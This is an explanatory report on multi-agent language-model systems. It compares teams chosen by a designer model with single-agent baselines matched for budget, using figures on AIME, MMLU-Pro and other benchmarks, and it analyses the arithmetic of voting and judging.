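# Designer models that choose a team of AI agents for each problem, compared with a single agent

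## Designers, executors and the three team structures

In an automatic multi-agent system, one language model, the designer, reads a problem and decides how many agents will work on it, what each will do and which agents will see which outputs. Other models, the executors, then solve, judge and criticise. Papers also call the designer an orchestrator, a planner or a meta-agent, and the executors workers or sub-agents. The idea is that some problems need more agents than others. One solver is enough for a routine sum, but a long geometry problem may need a second agent to check the solution.

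Researchers disagree about how often extra agents are worth the resources they use, partly because some count a system as one agent while others count the same system as a team.

### Agents, tokens and benchmarks

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and possibly tools, which works on a task in its own context. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, divide an agent into a model that does the reasoning, a set of actions (mostly calls to tools such as web search or a Python interpreter), a memory, and a rule that uses the history to choose the next action. The agent adds the result of each action to the history, then chooses another action. On a mathematics problem without tools, this loop may run only once, and the agent is then little more than a model with an instruction about its role.

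Models read and write text as tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and providers charge by the token. The context is everything a model has in front of it at one moment, including the instructions, the problem, and whatever it or other agents have written so far. The context window is its maximum size. Agents in a team usually have separate contexts, so each sees only the parts of the others' work that the system passes on. This loses information, but it also prevents a solver from copying a mistake it has not seen.

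In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its intermediate steps before answering. Having one agent do this once is the simplest way to solve a problem, and most papers start their comparisons with it.

Those comparisons use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and accuracy is the percentage a system solves correctly. Much of the evidence comes from AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers. One AIME problem is therefore worth 3.3 percentage points ("points" below), so a gap of three or four points between two systems may reflect a single problem. Averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't make up for the small number of problems. For programming benchmarks, evaluators run the submitted code against test cases.

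### One problem, from the designer to the answer

*MetaAgent-X* (2026) trains a small open model, Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters, to act as both designer and executor. Its appendix prints runs almost in full, so a reader can follow what each agent did. The programs its designer writes fall mainly into three structures:

- Single agent: one agent solves the problem directly.
- Ensemble with a judge: several solvers with different roles work in parallel without seeing each other, and another agent reads their answers and picks or combines them.
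- Reflection with a critic: one agent writes a solution, a second criticises or tests it, and the first revises.

One of the printed runs starts from a problem in the 2024 AIME. A grid has two rows and three columns, and each cell holds one digit. The two numbers read left to right must add up to 999, and the three numbers read top to bottom must add up to 99. The task is to count the ways to fill the grid.

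The designer labels the top row a, b, c and the bottom row d, e, f, and turns the two conditions into equations:

100(a + d) + 10(b + e) + (c + f) = 999

10(a + b + c) + (d + e + f) = 99

It then chooses an ensemble with a judge, reasoning that the problem allows several approaches and that comparing them would help catch mistakes. Finally, it writes the workflow script, a short Python program that creates three solvers and a judge, gives each an instruction and sets the order in which they run. None of the four agents has tools, and each gets one turn.

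The solver with the algebraic role miscopied the second equation, dropping b from its first term. This left a + c = 8, which has nine solutions, and b could be any of ten digits, so it answered 90. The solver with the geometric role used no geometry. It found that the first equation forces a + d, b + e and c + f each to equal 9, so d + e + f = 27 − (a + b + c). Substituting this into the second equation gives 9(a + b + c) = 72, so a + b + c = 8, which has 45 solutions in digits. The third solver began a case analysis of carries, contradicted itself and repeated the same passage until it ran out of tokens.

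The judge rechecked the derivation, rejected 90 because the first solver had misread the second condition, and returned 45, which is correct. A simple vote would have tied, with one ballot for 90, one for 45 and one blank, so the judge's reading of the work decided the answer. The developers picked this single run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a judge gets this right. With reflection, the answer would have depended on a critic noticing the missing b, while a single agent's answer would have depended on which of the three attempts it happened to make.

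On another problem from the same exam, about the odds of winning a lottery, the designer judged the counting straightforward and assigned one agent, which solved it.

### Why one team for every problem is wasteful

A fixed team spends roughly the same effort on the lottery problem as on the grid problem. *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of several arrangements on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, all using GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting as the executor model. In the self-consistency vote, one model answers the problem five times and the most common answer is chosen. In the debate, agents with different roles answer, read each other's answers and revise their own over five rounds, and then a final agent decides.

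| Arrangement | Model calls | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, chain of thought | 30 | 50,000 | 50.0% |
| Self-consistency vote | 156 | 250,000 | 57.5% |
| Solver with a critic | 112 | 140,000 | 60.8% |
| Debate | 332 | 370,000 | 62.1% |

The debate scored 12 points higher than the single agent but made eleven times as many calls. The single agent was already right on half the problems, and on those the extra ten or so calls per problem did not improve the result. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the debate gained under four points, again with eleven times as many calls.

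A team can also perform worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues compared the two on six benchmarks and found that using a team changed performance by anywhere from +80.8% on financial analysis to −70.0% on a planning task, in relative terms, so neither option is best for every task.

Several groups draw the same conclusion from this. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FlowReasoner*, object that a one-size-fits-all team cannot shift resources between individual requests. *Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Query-Specific Multi-Agent Workflows* (2025) proposes estimating how hard each request is and sizing the team to match. The argument is sound if a designer can tell the two kinds of problem apart before anyone has solved them, and if calling the designer costs less than it saves, but both assumptions need to be tested by experiment.

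### From hand-built teams to trained designers

People designed the first well-known teams by hand in 2023. MetaGPT and ChatDev arranged agents as small software companies, with roles such as programmer, tester and product manager, and the agents passed work along in a fixed order. Debate among agents appeared in the same year. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) credits MetaGPT and ChatDev as the pioneers of role-based teams, and notes that their developers tested them with models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 class. Their gains over single agents may not carry over to later models.

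In 2024 researchers began to use search to automate the design of agent systems. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses a language model to write new agents as Python code. The model is given an archive of earlier designs, proposes a new one and revises it twice for novelty. The program then tests the design on validation problems, with up to five rounds of repair if the code fails, and adds it to the archive for the next attempt. AFlow, from later the same year, also represents teams as code but uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of variants and keeps extending the promising ones.

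Search removed much of the manual work, but it still produces one fixed team workflow for a whole kind of task, such as all programming problems. A new kind of task needs a new search with its own set of test problems, and a single incoming request doesn't come with such a set.

The next step was to train the designer, for which two methods matter. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that it imitates example outputs. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt a task, scores the outcome with a reward (for instance, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one) and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning has become so important for agents because complete worked examples of long tasks are too expensive for people to write, whereas a reward needs only a way to check the result.

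Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the first method in *MAS-GPT*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 11,442 examples that each pair a problem with a team, so that it writes a new team for each problem in one response, without search. A month later, Gao and colleagues combined the two methods, using imitation first and then reinforcement learning. They used only programming tasks, because test cases provide the feedback there.

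Both projects trained only the designer and left the executors' weights unchanged. Papers now call such executors frozen. *MetaAgent-X* trains the executors as well. *CB-Orchestrator* (October 2026) moves back towards the older approach by searching once for a pool of good workflows and then learning which of them suits each request. It argues that writing a workflow for one problem and then discarding it is also wasteful.

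### Is a solver with a critic one agent or two?

Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as one in which a single model instance does all the reasoning, and perceives, plans and acts in one sequential loop. Self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own answer, stays inside that loop, and they explicitly exclude it from multi-agent collaboration. Ke and colleagues use nearly the same definition and also classify self-reflection as single-agent.

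The other usage is at least as common. *MetaAgent-X* counts a solver and a separate critic as two agents, and reflection as a team structure. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) likewise calls a system multi-agent when two or more models take roles such as generation, refinement and validation. Ye and colleagues use the term most broadly, counting even the self-consistency vote, in which no agent reads another's work, as a multi-agent method.

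The two camps are closer in theory than in practice. Kim and colleagues count agents, each with its own memory, so a critic with its own instructions and context could well pass as a second agent under their definition. In the code of Ke and colleagues, the reflection agent calls a solver and then a separate critic with its own instruction, for up to five rounds. Their results list both this agent and the debate agent as standalone agents. After training on mathematics, their designer gave every AIME 2024 problem to one sub-agent, usually one of these two. Ke and colleagues count this as choosing a single agent every time, but under Kim and colleagues' definition it could well count as choosing a team on most problems.

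The border is also hard to draw because, as *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) notes, the agents in most teams run on the same underlying model and differ only in instructions, tools and position. One conversation that switches instructions at each step can therefore stand in for the whole team. The paper shows that this conversation produces statistically the same transcripts as the team if tools behave predictably, the order of work depends only on what is visible in the conversation, and both versions generate text with the same randomness.

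This argument is persuasive for reflection, because the critic reads the solver's draft anyway. It fits an ensemble less well, because their implementation keeps all earlier text in the conversation and the second solver would read the first one's answer. On the grid problem, that might have passed the miscopied equation from one solver to the next.

Here, a solver and a separate critic count as a team, as in *MetaAgent-X*. The critic has its own instructions and context, someone has to decide to include it, and its tokens add to the cost. A model that rereads its own answer within one context is still a single agent.

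The narrower usage, which does not count reflection as teamwork, changes many headline figures, including structure share, the percentage of problems on which a designer picks a given structure. On AIME 2024, the trained designer in *MetaAgent-X* chose a single agent for 18.9% of problems, reflection for 70.0% and an ensemble for 11.1%. It therefore used a team on 81% of problems if reflection counts as teamwork, and on 11% if it does not. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the share of teams falls from 45% to 1%. Under the narrower usage, the designer would be counted as choosing a single agent 89% to 99% of the time across the paper's six benchmarks.

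The advantage over a single agent also depends on what counts as a single agent. The trained system of Ke and colleagues scored 66.3% on AIME 2024, which is 16 points above one chain of thought but only 4 points above their debate agent, if that counts as a single agent.

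## Setting a fair single-agent baseline

Anyone building or judging a team of agents first needs to know how well a single agent does with the same budget. A team of five makes at least five model calls per problem, and a model usually does better with five tries than with one. In the AIME 2024 results of Ke and colleagues, the debate beat a single chain of thought by 12 points, but a five-sample vote also beat it by 7.5. A matched budget removes this advantage by letting the single agent use as much of a named resource, such as tokens, as the team does.

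### Three ways to spend more on one model

The simplest way to give a single agent more computation is to allow it a longer chain of thought. Reasoning models write thinking tokens before they answer, and developers can raise the cap on them. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this with questions that a model can answer only by combining several facts. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, a single agent's accuracy rose from 29.0% with a cap of 100 thinking tokens to 41.8% with 1,000, but only to 42.6% with 10,000.

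Another way is the self-consistency vote, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. The answers can differ because models choose their tokens partly at random. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right on each independent try. The majority of five tries is then right 68% of the time. If the chance on each try is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting hurts on yes-or-no questions the model usually gets wrong. Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because wrong answers may differ from each other while the correct ones agree.

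Extra samples help less and less, because they come from the same model and tend to fail on the same questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, measured this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, with up to ten options per question. Across sixteen samples, correctness had an average pairwise correlation of 0.49. By the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of samples and ρ the correlation, these sixteen are equivalent to about 1.9 independent samples. Some of the correlation only reflects that certain questions are hard every time, but it helps explain why the accuracy of voting levels off.

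The third way is refinement in one context, where the model drafts an answer, comments on it and revises it. Each pass rereads everything written so far. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that this method did consistently worse on MMLU-Pro than a single chain of thought and used more compute. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, so the result may not hold for models trained to check their own work.

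A builder can also spend the money on a larger model. Wunderlich and colleagues also ran every arrangement they tested, including teams, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. None of these runs reached 53% on MMLU-Pro, while one pass of the 70-billion-parameter version scored 64.3%. The most elaborate arrangements of the small model used more computation than that pass.

PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) is a framework for comparing teams with single agents. Under PACE, an arrangement counts as single-agent if no call reads the output of a separate line of work and a fixed rule, such as a vote, combines the results. If a model reads several independent answers and picks one, the arrangement is a team. This report uses the same distinction, so a vote is a single-agent baseline and an ensemble with a judge is a team. A plain vote rarely works for programs and essays because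 separate attempts rarely match word for word. For such tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team that works over several rounds with the smallest possible team, which consists of independent attempts and one call that reads them all.

### What one run costs

An invented problem makes the costs easier to follow; its numbers are illustrative. The problem is 500 tokens long and a solution takes 2,000. Written tokens cost five times what read tokens cost, so a read token counts as one unit and a written token as five. One run then costs

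500 + 5 × 2,000 = 10,500 units.

A five-sample vote costs five times as much as one sample, or 52,500 units, because counting the votes takes only a line of code. Reading the problem makes up less than 5% of this, so the vote would still cost 50,500 units if the provider charged for reading it only once.

A debate costs more because its agents read each other's solutions. Suppose five agents each solve the problem, then each rereads the problem along with the other four solutions and writes a new one. They write ten solutions, or 20,000 tokens. They read the problem ten times and another agent's solution twenty times, or 45,000 tokens. With each written token counted as five units, the total is 45,000 + 5 × 20,000 = 145,000 units, nearly fourteen times the cost of a single run.

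### Six resources to match

How many samples the single agent should get in return depends on which resource the comparison matches. PACE lists six:

- Thinking tokens: the reasoning that models write before their answers, added up over all calls.
- Total tokens: everything read and written in all calls.
- Money: what the provider charges.
- Latency: the time the system needs to return an answer.
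- Samples: the number of independent attempts.
- Tool calls: uses of outside tools such as a compiler, a search engine or a set of tests.

On the example problem, three ways of counting the debate's cost give three different baselines.

| Matched resource | Debate | One run | Samples for the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tokens | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Money | 145,000 units | 10,500 units | 14 |
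| Total tokens | 65,000 | 2,500 | 26 |

Papers use all of these measures. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures a workflow's resource use by the length of all its messages. This is the measure in the first row, which leaves out rereading. It favours teams, because their members read far more than a single agent does. Counting total tokens favours the single agent, because it counts read and written tokens equally. Monetary cost falls between the two and is usually what a builder cares about. The vote has much lower latency than a debate, because all its samples can run at the same time, while the second round of a debate has to wait for the first.

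For a debate in which K agents work for T rounds and read only the previous round, PACE gives a general formula for matching total tokens. The single agent should get

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r samples,

where r is the solution's share of the tokens in one run. In the example r is 0.8, so five agents and two rounds give 10 + 20 × 0.8 = 26 samples. The second term grows with the square of the number of agents, so a large debate earns its single-agent rival a very large vote.

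A team and a single agent can't match on all six resources at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks evaluators to name the resources they will match before they see any results, log the rest, and give both sides the same tools. If only the team can run the test cases on a program, the comparison measures the value of the test cases.

### Splitting a team's gain in two

PACE then splits a team's lead over a single run into two parts:

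team − single run = (team − best single agent) + (best single agent − single run)

Here "best single agent" means the highest accuracy that any single-agent arrangement could reach within the team's budget. The first bracket is the coordination effect, the gain from agents reading each other's work. The second is the compute effect, the gain a single model could have got by using more compute.

Nobody can try every way of spending a budget, so in practice a vote stands in for the best single agent. If the vote scores below the true best, the coordination effect looks larger than it is. PACE therefore credits a team with a gain only if it beats a baseline that spent at least as much of the matched resource as the team did. It rules out a gain if a baseline that spent no more than the team scored at least as well. If the team beats only a baseline that spent less, the result is undetermined.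 In the example, when money is the matched resource, a five-sample vote that equals the debate's score rules out a gain, but the debate must beat a fourteen-sample vote to be credited with one.

In the AIME 2024 results of Ke and colleagues, two teams beat the five-sample vote. Under the rule, the gain from the solver with a critic counts because that team used little more than half as many tokens as the vote, though the gain is only one problem out of thirty. The debate used about 50% more tokens than the vote, so it would have to be compared with a vote of about eight samples, and we don't know whether it would still lead.

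The figures that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses to illustrate the split come from *Debate or Vote*, by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), and are averages over 14 pairs of a model and a benchmark. A single run scored 0.670 and a debate among five agents scored 0.715, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. A vote over the five debaters' first answers, given before they had read each other's, scored 0.747. The vote used less compute than the debate, so the rule allows the comparison without further matching. Computed before rounding, the compute effect is therefore at least +7.6 points and the coordination effect at most −3.1.

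Debate beat voting in six of the 14 pairs, tied in one and lost in seven, and the median difference was under one point. About half the average loss came from a single case, in which a small Qwen model scored 99% on arithmetic by voting and 76% after debating. These results are good evidence that debate isn't generally better than voting, but they don't show that it usually does harm.

### The audit of nine studies

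Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the same accounting to nine published studies, which covered 516 team configurations in total, and grouped the comparisons by the baseline each study used.

| Single-agent baseline | Comparisons | Team minus single agent |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Several samples with a vote | 360 | −5.1 points |
| Same cap on thinking tokens or iterations | 114 | −1.2 points |

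Teams trailed even a single pass overall, but one study supplies half of those 358 comparisons, and without it the difference shrinks to −0.5 points. The five studies that reported both a single pass and a vote are more informative. Teams beat the single pass in 123 of their 318 comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat the vote. Most of those 53 leads over the single pass were small enough to be due to chance.

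Across the last two rows of the table, teams were ahead in 26% of the 474 comparisons. By the author's estimate of random variation, teams clearly won 35 and clearly lost 171, and the differences in the other 268 could be due to chance. Under PACE's rule, 356 of the 516 configurations failed to beat some baseline that spent no more. In 51, the team beat a baseline with an equal ceiling or a higher cost, and 109 were undetermined.

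The audit has serious limits, which the author acknowledges. It isn't a systematic review, and the author chose the first five studies without a search protocol. One study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and the figures for matched caps come from only two studies. Six of the nine studies were intended to question multi-agent systems, including an audit of automatic designers by Jwalapuram and colleagues. Each study also tends to use one kind of baseline, so it is hard to separate the effect of the baseline from other differences between papers.

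The finding that all eight studies with sampled or matched baselines had negative averages also depends on including one arrangement from Tran and Kiela that PACE's own definitions treat as refinement by a single agent. Without it, that study's average rises from −0.7 to +0.2 points. Under the audit's statistical model, a new study could also still favour teams. So the audit is good evidence that weak baselines have inflated many reported gains, but weaker evidence about how often teams help in general.

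### Debate against the vote on MMLU-Pro

In a more controlled test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debates and votes on the same 250 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The five debaters started from the first five of sixteen independently sampled answers, so the debate differed from the vote only in the messages the debaters exchanged. The test also included a mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model answer, other copies read those answers and write improved ones, and a final copy combines them.

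| Arrangement | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1,172 | 40.8% |
| Vote over sixteen samples | 13,982 | 58.1% |
| Debate, five agents, three rounds | 19,571 | 56.7% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 13,409 | 50.8% |

The debate gained 16 points over a single pass, but the vote gained 17 with fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference between the debate and the vote runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so the debate may still have a small advantage. The mixture-of-agents was clearly worse than a vote that used the same number of tokens. Stopping the debate after the first round and voting on those five answers would have saved 78% of its tokens and lowered the score by 0.8 points, which is well within the noise.

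One problem visible in the logs is that the debaters were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Agents that read each other's output come to agree, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, for a vote or a user, that the answer is right.

Some of the 17 points came from the vote skipping unreadable samples rather than from better reasoning. The single pass hit its token limit or produced no readable answer on 16% of the questions, and these counted as wrong. A builder who sees a large gain from voting should therefore check whether raising the token limit would deliver part of it at lower cost.

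These results come from one small open model and may not hold for frontier models. The experiment also could not test a longer chain of thought, because the model has no thinking mode and wrote no more when told to think harder. In addition, all the agents saw the same question. When each agent saw only part of the evidence, debate beat voting, though both scored below chance.

A builder who tries many teams and keeps the best can also mistake chance for a real gain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated choosing among twenty teams, none of them truly better than the baseline. Testing the winner on the same problems used to choose it certified a gain in 24.6% of the simulations. Testing it on separate problems cut this to 2.0%.

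### Tran and Kiela's argument for the single agent

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win when thinking tokens are equal. Call the correct answer Y, everything in the single agent's context C, and the messages that agents in a team pass to each other M. The agents write M on the basis of C. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives

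I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Summarising a context for another agent can lose information about the answer but can never add any.

A single agent with the full context could write the team's messages itself and apply any rule that predicts the answer from them, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

The proof assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, but language models overlook details in long texts and are misled by irrelevant passages. When a model works from a degraded version of C, the inequality no longer guarantees that it has more information than a team with well-chosen messages.

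A more basic reason for caution is that the theorem describes an ideal reader with unlimited ability to reason. A chain of thought would be useless to such a reader too, since it also adds no information to the problem statement. Real models benefit from chains of thought because they need steps to work out what the problem statement already implies, and reading another agent's solution may help in the same way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem about agents that all see the same evidence, and concludes that it implies no ranking of debate and voting at equal tokens, so experiments are needed to compare them.

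### What happened as the budget grew

Tran and Kiela tested four models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks of questions that need several facts to answer. Each team had the same total cap on thinking tokens as the single agent, divided among its members. In the sequential team, a planner broke the question into steps, workers carried them out in order, and a final agent wrote the answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over all models and both benchmarks.

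| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens neither side produced useful reasoning, so the first row is weak evidence about teamwork. From 500 tokens upwards the single agent was ahead on average. The ensemble was nearly nine points behind at 1,000 tokens, where each member had only a fraction of the budget, but had almost caught up at 10,000. The single agent therefore had a clear advantage over an ensemble or a debate only on tight budgets, and the three were practically equal when tokens were plentiful. The sequential team still trailed by four points.

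The averages don't show one setting in which a team did better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a cap of 5,000 tokens, the debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5%, closing most of the gap. The same instruction did little for the open models and often made Qwen3 slightly worse. A fair baseline therefore needs a good prompt as well as an equal budget, and the best prompt varies by model.

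Because the budgets were caps, models could stop early, and the Gemini models often did. On MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 220 to 290 thinking tokens as a single agent, while the sequential team wrote around 500. Under PACE's rule this strengthens the case against the team, which used more tokens and scored less. But because the single agent stopped early, the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with its full budget. Tran and Kiela add that the token counts for Gemini are approximate and that they tested only text questions, without tools.

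Their error analysis compares Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent and as a sequential team on 1,175 MuSiQue questions. Both got 265 right, only the single agent got another 124, only the team got another 72, and both missed the remaining 714. Always using the single agent gives 33.1% accuracy, while a designer choosing between the two for each question could reach at most 39.2%. Some of that gain would be luck, because two runs of the same single agent would also disagree on some questions.

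To test the assumption about context, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text given to Qwen3-30B. The sequential team outperformed the single agent when they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones. The single agent still led when 30% were masked or replaced, when they added irrelevant sentences, and at the heaviest level of deletion. So the predicted reversal occurs, but under far heavier corruption than most real prompts contain.

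### A result in favour of teams

The main contrary evidence comes from Wunderlich and colleagues, who tested 34 configurations on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 70B. Each method could use up to about twenty times the computation of one chain of thought. A single chain of thought scored 64.3%, the best vote (with ten samples) 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%.

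They matched estimated computing time. Their formulas use the time of the slower of two processes, arithmetic and transferring the model's weights from memory. A model reads its prompt in one go but fetches its weights again for every token it writes. With the hardware and batch size they assume, writing a token takes about twelve times as long as reading one, which favors teams. By this measure, the five-agent debate on the example problem would use as much computing time as a vote of about 12 samples. Matching total tokens would give the vote 26 samples.

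Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the result as undetermined, because the study compares points on cost curves instead of matching the budget on each question. That seems a little harsh, since Wunderlich and colleagues report that the vote levelled off at around ten samples, so a larger vote would probably not have closed the gap.

Random variation is a bigger worry. With 1,000 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points either way. That is more than the debate's 1.3-point lead over the vote and about the size of the mixture's 2.7-point lead. Wunderlich and colleagues defend their result by pointing out that the pattern holds across neighbouring configurations, on a second benchmark and with the smaller Llama model.

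The two experiments on MMLU-Pro differ most in their results for the mixture-of-agents, and the choice of matched resource can't explain the difference. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's 8B experiment, the mixture scored 50.8%, about five points below a vote over five samples, which used far fewer resources by any measure. Model size alone doesn't explain it either, since some mixtures were still among the most efficient arrangements when Wunderlich and colleagues used an 8B model. The prompts and the layout of the mixture also differed, and either may matter. Neither experiment used a frontier reasoning model.

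Wunderlich and colleagues also sorted the questions by how many of twenty single runs solved each one. Heavy spending raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the easy questions and by 9.0 points on the hard ones. These gains are averages over all four methods, including the vote, so they support spending more on hard problems, whether or not the money goes to a team.

They recommend the vote when the budget is at most three times the cost of a single run, and a mixture above that. One small mixture was an ensemble with a judge, in which three copies of the 70B model answered separately and a fourth combined their answers. It scored 70.1%, compared with 68.7% for the ten-sample vote.

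## Running an ensemble with a judge

An ensemble with a judge differs from a self-consistency vote only in its last step, where another agent reads the solutions and picks an answer or writes a new one. To justify the extra call, the judge has to find right answers that counting votes would miss.

### The arithmetic of three solvers

Suppose three solvers each get 40% of problems right and their mistakes are independent. All three fail on 0.6³ = 21.6% of problems, so at least one is right on 78.4%. Exactly one is right on 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 43.2%, and two or more are right on the remaining 35.2%.

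A judge that only selects among the solvers' answers can't score above 78.4%, the share of problems where at least one answer is right. If it picks a right answer on a fraction s of those problems, it scores 0.784 × s. At s = 51%, that is about 40%, the same as running one solver or picking a solver at random, so the judge adds nothing.

A vote over the same three answers is harder to beat. If wrong answers never match and ties are broken at random, the vote succeeds whenever at least two answers are right (35.2%) and in a third of the cases where only one is right (14.4%), for a total of 49.6%. The judge needs s = 63% to match that. It can only beat the vote on problems with exactly one right answer, where the vote picks at random.

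Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the ceiling holds for any method that returns one of its members' answers. A builder can measure it before writing a judge by running the solvers on graded problems and counting those that all of them miss. Chen tested 67 models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17 of 330. On 79 GPQA questions, at least one model answered every question correctly in multiple-choice form, but all of them missed ten once Chen removed the options. Multiple choice therefore makes the ceiling look higher than it is, since some of the right answers are probably lucky guesses with no sound reasoning for a judge to recognise.

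### Why solvers fail together

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. Random sampling varies how a copy works through a problem, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of two draws from one model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. With a correlation of 0.906, thirty draws from one model were equivalent to 1.10 independent draws.

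Correlation between solvers changes the earlier arithmetic a great deal. Suppose each solver is right 75% of the time on the easy half of the problems and 5% of the time on the hard half. Average accuracy is still 40%, but the solvers' results have a correlation of 0.51, close to the 0.49 that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured between samples on MMLU-Pro.

| Three solvers, each right 40% of the time | Independent | Correlated |
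|---|---|---|
| At least one right (score of a perfect judge) | 78.4% | 56.4% |
| Exactly one right | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Two or more right | 35.2% | 42.6% |
| Vote, if wrong answers never coincide | 49.6% | 47.2% |
| s at which the judge equals a random pick | 51% | 71% |
| s at which the judge equals the vote | 63% | 84% |

Correlation between the solvers barely lowers the vote's accuracy, but it cuts a perfect judge's lead over the vote from 29 points to 9. Going from three solvers to five raises a perfect judge's accuracy by 14 points if the solvers are independent, but by only 5 if they are correlated to this degree.

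Using different models makes their errors less correlated, but not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found greater overlap, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

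Reasoning may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong samples were more likely to give the same answer with reasoning on, so agreement among reasoning models is weaker evidence of correctness than the vote arithmetic implies. Althoubi also tested alternatives to a plain vote, such as weighting each answer by signals from the model. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain vote.

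### Making the solvers differ

The easiest way to get varied answers from the solvers is to sample the same prompt at a high temperature, which makes the model choose its tokens more randomly. rLLM's tutorial *Multi-Agent Solver-Judge with @trajectory Decorator* includes working code that does this with two solvers at temperature 1.0.

Designers often add role labels as well, which change a model's instructions but not its knowledge. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of these labels in DyLAN, a system in which agents answer over several rounds and a ranking step keeps the strongest. A team with a physicist, a chemist and a biologist scored 53.4%, while a team of only generic assistants scored 54.4%. The one-point difference is too small to show that labels do harm, but it gives no reason to use them.

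Using different models is a more promising way to get varied answers, provided the models are about equally good. Chen compared repeated samples from the best model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.80, with an ensemble of models of similar accuracy, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42. With three answers each, the ensemble scored 2.7 points higher on average and led in all 60 ways of splitting the samples. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the lead fell to 2.0 points and could have been chance.

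Weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from fifteen models and found that, on hard questions, a vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member. Unlike a vote, a judge that reads the reasoning might avoid this.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports results for o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 on five mathematics and physics benchmarks. When the models worked alone, at least one of the three was right on 59.0% of problems. The strongest model scored 48.8% and a vote among the three scored 47.3%, so the vote often missed a correct answer that one of the models had given.

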